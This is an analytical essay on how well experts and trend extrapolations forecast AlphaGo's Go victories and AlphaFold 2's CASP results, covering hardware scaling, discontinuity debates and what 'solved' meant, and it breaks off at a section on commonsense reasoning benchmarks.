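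Miles Brundage, who studied AI forecasting, remembered things differently in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), published the day before the match against Lee began. He reported that in 2015 he asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, how long it would be until a program played Go better than any human. Bowling said five years at most. Brundage also wrote that he and others had publicly disputed Coulom's pessimism well before the announcement. He relayed a report that experts on game-playing AI had agreed, about a year earlier, that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress.

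Brundage had a reason to recall the optimists because he was arguing that people should be less surprised by AlphaGo. DeepMind likewise had a reason to recall the pessimists. Brundage's most useful observation, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory, was that he knew of no rigorous attempt to find out what experts expected of computer Go, and that the few people who had extrapolated its progress had come fairly close. Hiroshi Yamashita's 2011 forecast, for example, was off by only a year.

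These recollections suggest that many well-informed people expected to wait another five to ten years. AlphaGo probably did surprise them, but by years rather than decades.

### How "a decade early" spread

The claim that AlphaGo arrived a decade early comes largely from Coulom's remark. Big Think, a website that summarises ideas from other publications, had already changed the remark in its summary of the Wired article. It reported that "experts" predicted computer dominance in Go was "at least 10 years out", although the prediction came from one reluctant programmer who had said "maybe".

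In January 2016, Silver and colleagues wrote in Nature that people had believed a victory over a professional to be "at least a decade away", citing three works. The first two, by Jonathan Schaeffer and Martin Müller, dated from 2000 and 2002, so they could not show what anyone expected in 2015. In 2014, Schaeffer and Müller had written only that success would come "eventually". The third work, and the only recent one, was the Wired article containing Coulom's remark, which did not include the words "at least".

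On the day DeepMind announced the result, Silver and Hassabis (2016) told a wider audience in *AlphaGo* that "experts" had predicted it would take at least ten more years to beat an elite professional. The next day, Conn attributed an expectation of close to a decade to "most AI researchers", although nobody had polled them. A large survey asked AI researchers about Go later in 2016, after AlphaGo had won. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* repeated the forecast without naming a forecaster. During the match against Lee, *Another one bites the dust* (2016), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, described the forecast as something "many believed".

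The wording then became more dramatic. "At least a decade away" was a forecast of the wait, but "a decade early" means that AlphaGo won ten years before the expected date. If Coulom is the source, the expected date was 2024 and AlphaGo was about eight years early. Hassabis nevertheless wrote in 2026 that it had won "a decade before many experts thought possible", though Coulom never said that an earlier victory was impossible. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page omits "many", so its claim covers experts in general.

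The milestone also changed. Levinovitz had asked about winning without a handicap, and the Nature article referred to defeating a professional. Fan was a professional, but he ranked 633rd in the world, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Later versions of the milestone were about defeating a world champion, which is much harder.

Later articles also took Hut's guess of a hundred years out of context. A 2014 New Yorker article, quoted in the blog post *Notch one more for computers*, left out his name and attributed his words to the New York Times article itself, which made the guess sound like the conclusion of a report on the state of AI. Smithsonian magazine named him in 2016 but treated his guess as a schedule. A reader could easily infer that AI experts had thought a computer victory at Go was a century away, although the only specialists with a known forecast from that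 summer were those in Cook's survey, and Tromp had thought them too optimistic.

### Forecasts for the match against Lee Sedol

Forecasts made in the six weeks between the announcement and the match are better evidence, because they were about a specific event with a known date, opponent and number of games. Forecasters also knew how AlphaGo had played in October, but not how much it had improved since then.

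In a statement before the match, Lee said he had heard that AlphaGo was "surprisingly strong and getting stronger", but was confident that he could win "at least this time". He had only seen it beat Fan, a much weaker player, and Go experts had found mistakes in its play in those games.

Scientific American's reprint also includes predictions from people who knew computer games or professional Go. Schaeffer, who had created the champion draughts program Chinook, would have bet on Lee Sedol. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy who lacked experience, and recalled that eight years had passed between chess machines starting to beat grandmasters regularly and Kasparov's defeat. But he thought the gap had shrunk enormously and that AlphaGo could beat the best humans "within a year or two". Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side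 a 50% chance. David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, said his team would be "very disappointed" to lose, though he admitted anything was possible.

AI researchers outside DeepMind were cautious but did not expect humans to stay ahead for long. Conn quoted Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, who pointed out that Lee was considerably stronger than Fan. But because Fan had not won a single formal game, Russell could not confidently predict "that human supremacy will last much longer". Bart Selman thought it "quite likely that superhuman Go play is within reach". On 8 March, Brundage gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of winning. He had extrapolated from DeepMind's data on how AlphaGo's strength grew with more hardware, and had noticed how confident Hassabis seemed. Hassabis, unlike outsiders, could compare the current version with the one that had beaten Fan.

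Hajin Lee put AlphaGo's chance of winning at 50%, so its victory carried one bit of surprisal. The score was more surprising than the victory. If the players had been equally strong and the games independent, AlphaGo would have had a 6/32 chance of winning at least four of the five games, which is about 19%, or 2.4 bits.

Wikipedia's *Computer Go* reports that AlphaGo won the first three games against Lee, lost the fourth and won the fifth. The third win, on 12 March, decided the match. Schaeffer had predicted that the program would take a year or two to beat the best humans, but it took a little over six weeks.

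## Go: whether AlphaGo broke the trend in playing strength

Go programs had played people on public servers for years, so anyone could estimate when they would reach the level of the best professionals by extending the trend in their ranks, without relying on opinions. In 2012, this extrapolation gave a date very close to the real one. By the end of 2015, the estimate was much less certain because progress had stalled.

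### Ranks and handicap stones

Amateur Go ranks start at 30 kyu for beginners and count down to 1 kyu. The next rank up is 1 dan, and from there the numbers rise. Each step is worth about one handicap stone, so a 5-dan player who gives a 2-dan player three stones should have a roughly even game.

Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, with much smaller steps. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, treats each professional step as a third of a stone and equates professional 9 dan with amateur 9 dan. The graph needs these rough assumptions to combine many kinds of game. A program at amateur 5 dan is four stones weaker than a typical 9-dan professional under these assumptions.

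### Extending the line from 2012

In February 2012, the software developer Chris Ball listed Zen's ranks on KGS, an online Go server, in his blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go*. Zen was 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. Leitl (2012) copied the post to a mailing list the next day in *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*, so the figures must predate AlphaGo.

Zen had gained slightly more than one stone a year. At one stone a year, it would close the remaining four-stone gap with a typical 9-dan professional by early 2016. The very best players are stronger than that, and if we allow up to one more stone for the difference, Zen would match them by early 2017. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie in May 2017.

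Ball saw "no principled reason" to expect Zen to stop improving, but he didn't name a year, so the crossing date here is calculated from his figures. It is sensitive to the inputs. At Zen's exact pace of four ranks in three years, gaining four stones would have taken until early 2015. But two readers commented that KGS ranks overstated Zen's strength and that it was really about 3 dan by European standards, which Ball accepted as reasonable. Two extra stones would move the crossing to 2018 or 2019.

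According to Brundage, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in playing strength in 2011 and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans four years later, in 2015. Brundage described this forecast in March 2016, after Fan Hui's defeat, so his account is slightly weaker evidence than Yamashita's original would be.

Other people predicted later dates from the same progress. In June 2011, a Go player posting as yoyoma announced in the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* that two programs had reached 5 dan. Another member called the progress "stunning" and guessed that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" away, which was about five years too long.

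### The slowdown after 2012

Zen reached 6 dan on KGS in March 2012 in fast games, where programs were about a stone stronger than in slow ones. In *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, yoyoma (2012) then asked forum members how long it would take for a program to consistently hold 7 dan. Of the 27 who voted, 22 said less than two years. One member wrote that even two years "would be a major slowdown".

Zen first reached 7 dan on 28 January 2016, almost four years later. The correct answer was between three and five years, and nobody had chosen it.

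Suppose someone had repeated the extrapolation in December 2015, when the best KGS rank was still 6 dan and three stones remained:

- Since mid-2009, programs had gained five stones in about six and a half years. At that pace, they would reach 9 dan in late 2019.
- Since June 2011, they had gained only one stone in four and a half years. At that pace, they would reach 9 dan in about 2029.

In 2014 Rémi Coulom guessed "maybe ten years", which is in the middle of this range. Brundage doubted that an extrapolation would ever have given ten years or more, particularly after the progress of 2015. He was right about the longer series, but someone who gave more weight to recent years could easily have got ten years or more.

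Yamashita (2020), in *CGOS max rating graph*, plotted the best ratings on the Computer Go Server, where programs play one another. Yamashita described slow progress up to 2012 and a "big jump" in 2016, when programs began using deep learning. But the server was offline from 2012 to 2015, so the graph can't show how much of the improvement came before 2016.

### Neural networks before AlphaGo

The slowdown was already ending when DeepMind announced its result. According to computer-go.info, programmers began to consider deep neural networks for Go in late 2014. Facebook's program, darkforest, had only one or two people working on it. Brundage reported that darkforest's best version had reached a solid 5 dan, two or three ranks higher than a few months earlier, and that its developers knew several easy ways to improve it.

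Zen's rise to 7 dan reportedly also came from adding neural networks. Zen reached that rank one day after DeepMind's announcement, running on a server with just two 12-core processors. The rank looked doubtful at first because Zen had played only one even game against a 7-dan player. Within three days, it had beaten two 7-dan and two 8-dan players, one of them a European professional, but a forum member pointed out that the scoring gave Zen a small advantage.

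These programs were still far weaker than AlphaGo. Silver and Hassabis reported that AlphaGo lost one of 500 games in DeepMind's tests against commercial versions of the leading programs. As yoyoma noted, it won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen even when it gave them four handicap stones. A forecaster who had noticed the recent improvement would have predicted an earlier date, but had no evidence that anyone was already this far ahead.

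### How much of AlphaGo's strength came from hardware

Brundage argued that AlphaGo's lead was less impressive given the hardware it used. Its largest version ran on 1,920 CPUs (general-purpose processors) and 280 GPUs (graphics processors, which run neural networks quickly). He found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs.

Silver and colleagues had measured how AlphaGo's rating changed with its hardware, at two seconds a move. The table gives five of their results.

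| CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 | |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 557 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 152 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 250 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 28 |

Hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to over 3,000, roughly the difference between a strong amateur and a professional. Brundage pointed out that the version with 48 CPUs and one GPU was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest Zen. He concluded that much of AlphaGo's lead came from running on far more hardware than its rivals.

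The table's details weaken this argument. More than half of the total gain came from adding a second GPU, probably because one GPU could not keep up with the 40 parallel searches that depended on it. By the Elo formula, the two-GPU version should score about 96% against the one-GPU version. The largest version had 35 times as many GPUs as the eight-GPU version, but should score only about 83% against it. AlphaGo therefore needed a good computer, but not a data centre, to be much stronger than other programs.

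Facebook's program is another reason to doubt that hardware explains most of AlphaGo's lead. Its largest version used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as the single-machine version of AlphaGo, but only 8 CPUs. Brundage noted that nobody had compared the two programs on equal hardware, so the size of AlphaGo's software advantage remains uncertain.

The extra hardware may have mattered more against Fan Hui. The version he played ran on many machines and was just above the estimated range of his own strength. The single-machine version was within that range, and Brundage thought Fan might have won some or even all of his games against it.

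Before the match against Lee, Brundage took the relationship between GPUs and AlphaGo's rating at two seconds a move and extrapolated it to the equivalent of about five minutes a move. This gave a rating of around 3,500, close to Lee's level, without assuming any improvement in the software. He acknowledged that extra hardware might help less at higher levels of skill.

### A jump, or a sudden rise in effort

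Eliezer Yudkowsky regards AlphaGo as a clear break in the trend. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes him distinguishing progress in technology from progress in performance. He argues that AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI techniques, but a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights doesn't necessarily have 95% of the final system's ability. The earlier techniques can form a smooth sequence even if, as he put it, "they wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability".

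Yudkowsky's interest in the question came from a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how quickly AI might overtake humans. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson expected progress to depend on knowledge and components built up by many companies, which would make it hard for one laboratory to get far ahead. Yudkowsky argued that DeepMind's results counted against this view in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned without any human games and became superhuman after three days of playing itself. In about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far beyond human level. Yudkowsky also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

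Brundage thought AlphaGo had not necessarily broken the trend. Small teams with modest computers had achieved most of the earlier ranks, whereas DeepMind had 15 to 20 people, including experts on computer Go, as well as a large collection of human games from KGS and far more hardware. A large increase in effort should produce faster progress, so he wanted to compare AlphaGo with a trend adjusted for effort, data and hardware. The website computer-go.info also lists sponsorship by large corporations among the reasons programs improved.

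Nobody had measured how much an extra programmer or GPU improves a Go program, so one could explain almost any jump by saying that the adjusted trend was steeper. Brundage recognised this, writing that it "isn't obvious" whether AlphaGo had departed from the adjusted trend. He also allowed that AlphaGo might have been "a few years ahead of schedule" by reported performance alone.

Later results strengthened the case that DeepMind's methods mattered as well as its resources. The version that beat Lee ran on 48 of Google's specialised AI chips, while the one that beat Ke Jie ran on four and was rated about 1,100 points higher. Those chip counts exclude training, which needed much more computing power. Brundage had also said that the methods would be more impressive if they succeeded through self-play alone, as AlphaGo Zero later did.

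Even so, a jump in published results doesn't prove that progress jumped inside DeepMind. Issawiki raises the question of how good DeepMind's second-best attempt was and how many designs it tried. If DeepMind had a long series of steadily improving prototypes, its own researchers would have seen a steep but continuous rise. Hassabis's confidence before the match against Lee is consistent with this, but the public record isn't enough to show whether it happened.

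The two explanations have different implications for other fields. Few companies had a reason to spend heavily on computer Go, so one wealthy laboratory could increase the effort enormously. If that increase caused most of the jump, similar jumps should be less common in fields where many companies already spend a lot. If a small technical change caused most of the jump, similar jumps could happen in any field.

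### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) measures jumps in many other technologies the way the group did for chess, by how many years of progress at the previous rate each jump equals. It calls a jump of 10 to 100 years a "moderate" discontinuity and anything larger a "large" one.

The group completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends, and found a discontinuity of at least ten years in 20 of the trends. It had looked for likely examples, so the proportion for technology in general should be lower. The cases include chess and image recognition, neither of which had a discontinuity that large. They do not include Go, so the study can't settle the argument about AlphaGo.

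Its definition still helps explain why people disagree, because the result depends on which earlier rate of progress is used. On a single machine, AlphaGo won most of its games against Crazy Stone and Zen after giving them a four-stone handicap, which computer-go.info counts as three and a half stones. AlphaGo was therefore at least three and a half stones stronger. At the 2012 extrapolation's rate of one stone a year, that lead equals about three and a half years of progress, well short of a discontinuity. At the pace since June 2011, it equals about sixteen years, which would count as a moderate discontinuity.

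DeepMind later said that the version that beat Lee could give the version that beat Fan a three-stone handicap. Adding those stones makes the lead at least six and a half stones, equal to six and a half years of progress at the faster pace and 29 at the slower one. But matches between versions of the same program can exaggerate the difference in strength. For both versions, whether AlphaGo was a discontinuity depends mainly on which years define the earlier trend.

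Over a longer period, progress looks gradual. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimated that programs had passed human beginners by 1987 and dated superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. There are 38 steps between 30 kyu and 9 dan, so programs gained at most about one and a quarter stones a year on average, close to Zen's pace before 2012. But Grace warned that the early data are poor, and a thirty-year average could include a jump at the end.

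### The date and the spending

The approximate date of AlphaGo's victory was foreseeable in 2011 or 2012, though the forecasts were partly lucky. Progress after 2012 was slower than the trend implied, and AlphaGo then caught up with the trend in one step. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the slowdown, but not DeepMind's project, would have given a later and less accurate date.

Other programs reached professional level soon afterwards. Zen lost narrowly to Mi Yuting, a top professional, in March 2017 (Morawiecki, 2017, *Zen lost to Mi Yu Ting*). In July, Zen and another program, CGI, each beat the 9-dan professional Chou Chun-hsun 2–0 without a handicap, according to computer-go.info. By late that month, Zen had 84 wins and 18 losses against professionals (Fairbairn, 2017, *Pros making progress against AI*). These results fit the 2012 extrapolation well, but they can't show what would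 have happened without AlphaGo, because DeepMind had published AlphaGo's methods in January 2016 and Zen had gained a corporate sponsor, Dwango.

Nobody could have predicted from a list of KGS ranks that Google would buy DeepMind in 2014, or that DeepMind would assign so many people and computers to Go. Brundage suggested that the same algorithms might have jumped from amateur to superhuman strength in one step if nobody had used them on a large scale for another 10 or 20 years, because the hardware would have been so much better by then. He therefore wanted researchers to publish regular forecasts for different levels of effort, data and hardware. In 2014, such a forecast could have given one date for a hobbyist with a desktop computer and another for twenty researchers backed by Google.

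## Protein structure prediction: what was expected before AlphaFold 2

People forecasting progress in protein structure prediction had better data than those forecasting progress in Go. Researchers have tested their programs on new proteins every two years since 1994, so anyone could extrapolate the scores, but few people did so in writing. The most precise forecast, from December 2018, implied an average score of about 85 on the hardest proteins in 2022. AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020, about two years earlier than that forecast implied, although the forecaster later remembered expecting a longer wait.

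### The problem and the blind test

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. What the protein does in the body depends on that shape. Christian Anfinsen won a Nobel Prize in 1972 for showing that the sequence of amino acids should be enough to determine the shape. But finding a shape by experiment can take years and needs expensive equipment, so biologists spent half a century looking for a way to compute it from the sequence.

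CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) tests programs that try to predict protein structures. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP) – Round XIV*. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just determined, or will soon determine, but have not made public. They send the proteins' sequences to about 100 teams, which usually have three weeks to submit predictions. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing which team made each prediction.

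The main score is called GDT_TS, for "global distance test, total score". As the research institute VIB explains in its course material, assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one as closely as possible and check one carbon atom in each amino acid. They work out what percentage of these atoms are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and average the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, about the width of a small atom. If a program places 40% of the atoms within 1 ångström, 65% within 2, 85% within 4 and 95% within 8, its score is:

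GDT_TS = (40 + 65 + 85 + 95) / 4 = 71.25

The CASP organisers Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues explain how to interpret the scores in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP) – Round XIII* (2019). A random model typically scores between 20 and 30. A model above 50 usually has the right overall shape, and one above about 75 has many of the atomic details right. Above 90, the remaining differences between the model and the experimental structure are about as large as the experimental errors, according to *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), CASP's press release announcing AlphaFold 2's result.

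### Ten flat years, then two jumps

The hardest targets are proteins for which a program can't find a similar sequence with a known structure to copy. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who built structure prediction programs, wrote just after the 2018 round that scores on these targets had been basically flat for about ten years before 2012 (AlQuraishi 2018, *AlphaFold @ CASP13*).

Progress resumed when programs got better at predicting which amino acids touch each other in the folded protein. Amino acids that touch often mutate together, so a program can compare related proteins and look for pairs that did so. For about fourteen years, only around 20% of the programs' most confident predictions were right. Better statistical methods raised this to 47% in 2016, and deep learning raised it to 70% in 2018.

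| Round | Best score on the hardest targets | Next-best team | Correct guesses about contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2012 | roughly flat | | about 20% |
| 2014 | slightly higher | | slightly higher |
| 2016 | about 40 | | 47% |
| 2018 | 58 (AlphaFold) | about 52 | 70% |
| 2020 | 87 (AlphaFold 2) | about 61 | no further gain |

The 2016 figure comes from *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018), a blogger's summary of AlQuraishi's essay. The 2018 and 2020 scores and DeepMind's lead over the next team come from a Fortune article, *In a major scientific breakthrough A.I. predicts the exact shape of proteins* (2020). The 2020 score of 87 is a median, while the 2018 score of 58 is an average, but this hardly affects the comparison because the 2018 median was 59.

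DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018. Its original AlphaFold predicted how far apart each pair of amino acids was likely to be, instead of only whether they touched, and then adjusted the protein's shape to fit those distances. AlQuraishi estimated that its improvement over the previous round was 1.8 times the recent average improvement. He pointed out that the gain from 2014 to 2016 had been about as large and had produced few headlines.

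In 2018, the winner was a bigger surprise than the progress. A few weeks before the results, the academic Jinbo Xu had published a method that also predicted distances, and some participants expected him to win. AlQuraishi thought that Xu's group and another led by Yang Zhang knew enough between them to build something that might have rivalled AlphaFold. If they had continued separately, he wrote, the field might not have seen the combined improvement until the next round, in 2020.

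AlphaFold 2 had a largely new design. Its neural network worked directly on the sequences of related proteins and produced the atoms' coordinates itself. Its median score across all targets was 92.4, and about two-thirds of its predictions scored above 90.

### What specialists wrote before November 2020

AlQuraishi's 2018 essay gave different forecasts for different versions of the problem. For predicting a protein's overall shape, he extended the trend in scores, including AlphaFold's result, and found that the problem might count as solved "in two CASPs, i.e. four years", at an average score of about 85. Later in the essay he called something like a solution "conceivable within ~5 years". But he thought predicting a shape from a single sequence, without using related proteins, could "just as well be 20 years out". He wasn't sure anyone had made detectable progress towards the accuracy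 drug designers need, and he thought an explanation of how proteins fold was very far off.

He didn't present the four-year figure as his best guess. He warned that there was no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas, and that laboratories were not producing new structures any faster than before. He also suspected that people had left the conference too optimistic, since the arrival of a company like DeepMind in the field was a one-time event.

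The essay had been published by 21 December 2018, when the blogger automatic-ally discussed it and noted that only about two more gains the size of AlphaFold's would take the score to its maximum. A peer-reviewed version, *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019), appeared the following May.

In October 2019, thirteen months before AlphaFold 2's results, CASP's organisers (Kryshtafovych and colleagues, including co-founder John Moult) wrote that the new methods "essentially solve" the problem of predicting a single protein's overall shape when enough related sequences are known. But they said the methods were "still a long way from the accuracy of X-ray structures". They expected further progress in 2020 and gave no date for reaching experimental accuracy.

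The team behind Foldit, an online game in which players fold proteins, reached a similar conclusion after the 2018 round. Its post *AlphaFold* called DeepMind's result an incredible achievement but described the problem as "still far from 'solved'". The post gave no date for a solution either.

The organisers had also assumed that learning from data would reach a limit, and that programs would need to simulate the physics of the atoms to reach high accuracy. For this reason, in 2008 they added a category in which participants try to improve a rough model. In 2021, Kryshtafovych and colleagues acknowledged that the assumption was apparently wrong. Anyone who had shared it would have had good reason to expect a long wait, because the simulations often got stuck before reaching the right shape.

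None of these documents gives a probability. The phrase "a long way" is consistent with a 20% chance of experimental accuracy in 2020, which would make the surprisal 2.3 bits, or with a 1% chance, which would make it 6.6 bits. A prediction market could have provided a probability. Metaculus has a question on whether there will be a breakthrough in accurately predicting protein structure before 2031, but the 99% forecast on a 2025 copy of its page reflects what forecasters knew by then.

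There are too few forecasts to show whether specialists as a group expected an advance like AlphaFold 2 soon or decades later than it came. AlQuraishi was well informed, but he was only one person, and he wrote just after a result that had changed many people's minds.

### Extrapolating with and without 2018

The CASP scores provide a check that doesn't rely on written forecasts. AlphaFold's gain in 2018 was about 18 points on the hardest targets. If that was 1.8 times the recent average, the average gain from 2012 to 2016 was about 10 points per round, which puts the best score in 2012 at about 20. Scores had been flat for the previous decade, so the best score in 2002 was also about 20. The table extends a straight line from each set of rounds.

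| Rounds used | Gain per round | Score expected in 2020 | First round at 85 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2016 | 3 | 46 | 2048 |
| 2012–2016 | 10 | 60 | 2026 |
| 2012–2018 | 13 | 71 | 2024 |
| 2016–2018 | 18 | 76 | 2022 |
| Actual result | | 87 | 2020 |

These figures are rough, partly because the mix of hard targets changes from round to round. The 2012 score of 20 is no better than a random model's, so the true score was probably higher, and progress up to 2016 was probably slower than the table shows.

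Before the 2018 round, a forecast depended almost entirely on how much weight the forecaster gave to the flat years. Extrapolating from the whole period gave a score of 85 in the late 2040s, while extrapolating from only the recent rounds gave 2026. A forecast of "decades" was therefore defensible in 2017, but it was much harder to defend by December 2018, because the lines that include AlphaFold's first result reach 85 in 2022 or 2024. AlQuraishi's figure for 2022 is close to the third line, which gives 83 for that year.

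Even the steepest line falls 11 points short of the 2020 result. A straight line should also be too optimistic near the top of the scale, where a program must get small details right as well as the overall shape. AlQuraishi showed in 2018 that programs were much further from a solution on a stricter version of the score. AlphaFold 2 was therefore a jump even for people who had revised their expectations after the 2018 result.

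Only DeepMind made the jump. Extending the 2012 to 2016 line, which predates DeepMind's arrival, gives 50 for 2018 and 60 for 2020, close to the next-best teams' scores of about 52 and 61. Without DeepMind's example, the other teams might have fallen below the line. According to MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020), many of them adapted their programs to work more like the first AlphaFold, and more than half of the entries in 2020 used deep learning.

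Extra effort explains less of AlphaFold's success than of AlphaGo's, although in both cases a company put far more effort into the problem than earlier teams had. Few researchers had worked on Go programs, whereas AlQuraishi counted dozens of academic groups working on protein structure, with probably a hundred or more researchers. DeepMind's team for the first AlphaFold had about ten. The CASP organisers thought the other participants together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but were split into small competing groups. AlQuraishi added that these groups guarded their discoveries until each round's results came out, so they learned from one another only once every two years.

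The AlphaFold case weakens the reassuring idea that jumps are unlikely in fields where many teams already work. DeepMind had a coordinated team with unusual skill in machine learning. But large companies had mostly stayed away, and AlQuraishi complained that drug companies had spent almost nothing on the problem. The case therefore doesn't show what happens when several rich companies compete.

### What surprised people in 2020

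People who reacted to AlphaFold 2 were surprised by different things. In Scientific American's *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, Moult told reporters that "in some sense the problem is solved" and called it "a big deal", but he did not say when he had expected it. In his opening slides for the conference, *Advancing solutions to the Protein Folding Problem* (2020), Moult quoted Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, who was reacting to the size of the jump when he concluded that the team was either close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow".

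The claim that the result came early appeared in DeepMind's own announcement, where Venki Ramakrishnan said it had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted. CASP's press release did not include that claim. Ramakrishnan had won a Nobel Prize for determining a structure by experiment, so he knew many biologists who might have held that view, but he named none of them. His remark is more consistent with a forecast based on the long period of flat progress than with anything specialists wrote after 2018.

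Both the size of the advance and its timing surprised AlQuraishi. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), he recalled that when he heard DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he assumed a median score of about 80. Even that would have meant making four years of expected progress in two. When he learned that the score was 92.4, he wrote, "Never in my life had I expected to see a scientific advance so rapid." Some people on Twitter said he had predicted the result in 2018, which he firmly denied.

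His denial rests partly on an expectation he had not published. He recalled thinking in 2018 that programs would need about another ten years to get the details right, so that most targets would not score above 90 until the late 2020s. By that standard, AlphaFold 2 was seven to nine years early. He gave this account only after the result, but it is more reliable than most recollections because he gave it within days of the result and it concerned his own view.

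AlQuraishi remembered expecting a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022, which doesn't quite match his essay. By the organisers' conversion, a score of 80 corresponds to an error of about 2.5 ångströms and a score of 90 to about 1.5, so the 85 in his essay means roughly 2. He therefore remembered expecting less progress than his published trend implied. He may never have believed the trend, given how many warnings he attached to it. Or the shock of the result may have made his earlier expectations seem lower than they were, as in the disputed reversal of hindsight bias.

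### What counted as solving the problem

Whether a forecast came true depends on what "solved" means. AlQuraishi listed five problems that people call protein folding, from predicting the shape of one section of a protein to describing how the whole protein folds. He thought AlphaFold 2 had solved structure prediction for single proteins. In his view, most of the remaining problems were engineering, which might be very difficult but where a solution was known to exist. The exception was describing the folding process, which he thought might take 5, 10 or 100 years.

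| Meaning of "solved" | Forecast before November 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| right overall shape for a single protein | "essentially" solved already (organisers, 2019) | solved for most targets in 2018 |
| average of about 85 on the hardest targets | 2022 if the trend continued (AlQuraishi, 2018) | median of 87 in 2020 |
| accuracy close to experiment | "a long way" off (organisers, 2019) | about two-thirds of targets in 2020 |
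| prediction from one sequence alone | perhaps 20 years (AlQuraishi, 2018) | works for some proteins |
| explanation of how a protein folds | "very far" off (AlQuraishi, 2018) | not solved by AlphaFold 2 |

The organisers' forecast of "a long way" looks worst, because the wait was thirteen months. The forecast of twenty years is harder to judge. Kryshtafovych and colleagues noted that AlphaFold 2's accuracy in CASP did not fall for proteins with few known relatives. In larger tests, DeepMind found that it did fall when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences, though some predictions were still very accurate with only one sequence. AlQuraishi himself did not consider the problem solved, and wrote in 2020 that AlphaFold 2 was "not working from single sequences".

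Critics objected to calling the problem solved for two reasons. First, a real protein folds without using the sequences of related proteins, so a program that uses them has not solved the original problem. Second, a solution should explain how proteins fold. Some scientists had argued since 1968 that a protein has too many possible shapes to find the right one without following a specific pathway, which would make the pathway part of the problem. The organisers rejected this argument because a protein's energy falls as it folds, which guides it towards the right shape, and because researchers have designed many proteins that fold successfully without designing a pathway for them.

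Crystallographers, who determine structures by experiment, had doubts about the accuracy. In *DeepMind and CASP14*, published by the International Union of Crystallography, John Helliwell discussed the press release's claim that predictions scoring above 90 differed from experimental structures by no more than experimental error. He pointed out that the details of an experimental structure can vary with the measurement temperature, and that crystallographers have had a formal index of precision since 1999. AlQuraishi accepted that designing drugs often requires errors below one ångström, which AlphaFold 2 could not guarantee.

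In some cases the prediction may have been more accurate than the experimental structure. One of AlphaFold 2's lowest scores was for a protein whose structure researchers had determined by nuclear magnetic resonance, and a later analysis found that the best predictions fitted the raw measurements better than the published structure did. Another low score was for one unit of a bacterial structure made of 52 interlocking copies. Each unit's shape is changed by the neighbouring copies, but the participants didn't know how the copies fitted together.

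The strictest definitions are still in use. The forecasting question *Will the protein folding problem be essentially solved before 2040?* requires an explanation of how proteins fold and how other molecules in the cell assist them, as well as predictions more accurate than AlphaFold 2's. By those criteria, AlphaFold 2 did not solve the problem, so it could not have solved it early.

### Forecasts made after AlphaFold 2

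In December 2020, AlQuraishi also predicted that going from single proteins to complexes, in which several proteins fit together, would be easier than solving single proteins had been. This time he was right. Proteopedia's *Theoretical models* reports that the success rate for complexes rose from 31% in 2020 to 90% in the next round, in 2022, largely because teams had built a version of AlphaFold 2 into their own programs.

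Other forecasters were too confident that DeepMind would win again. In Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021), 127 forecasters gave Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, a 90% chance of winning the 2022 round. DeepMind did not enter, so the answer was no, with a surprisal of 3.3 bits. One Metaculus essayist had given only 40%, because the company might decide it had nothing left to gain from winning again.

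## Commonsense reasoning tests: what their makers and critics expected

Researchers have argued about what counts as solving commonsense reasoning, as they did about protein folding after AlphaFold 2. Commonsense reasoning means using everyday knowledge, such as the fact that a large object won't fit into a small container. Many researchers saw it as a main obstacle to general AI and wrote benchmarks (fixed sets of problems for scoring AI systems) to measure it. On the best-known benchmark, the Winograd Schema Challenge, the top score rose from little better than guessing in 2016 to 90% in November 2019.

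Hardly anyone had published a date by which they expected machines to pass commonsense reasoning tests. People mostly predicted which methods would fail, or what passing would prove. Such predictions can turn out wrong, but their error can't be measured in years.

### One changed word

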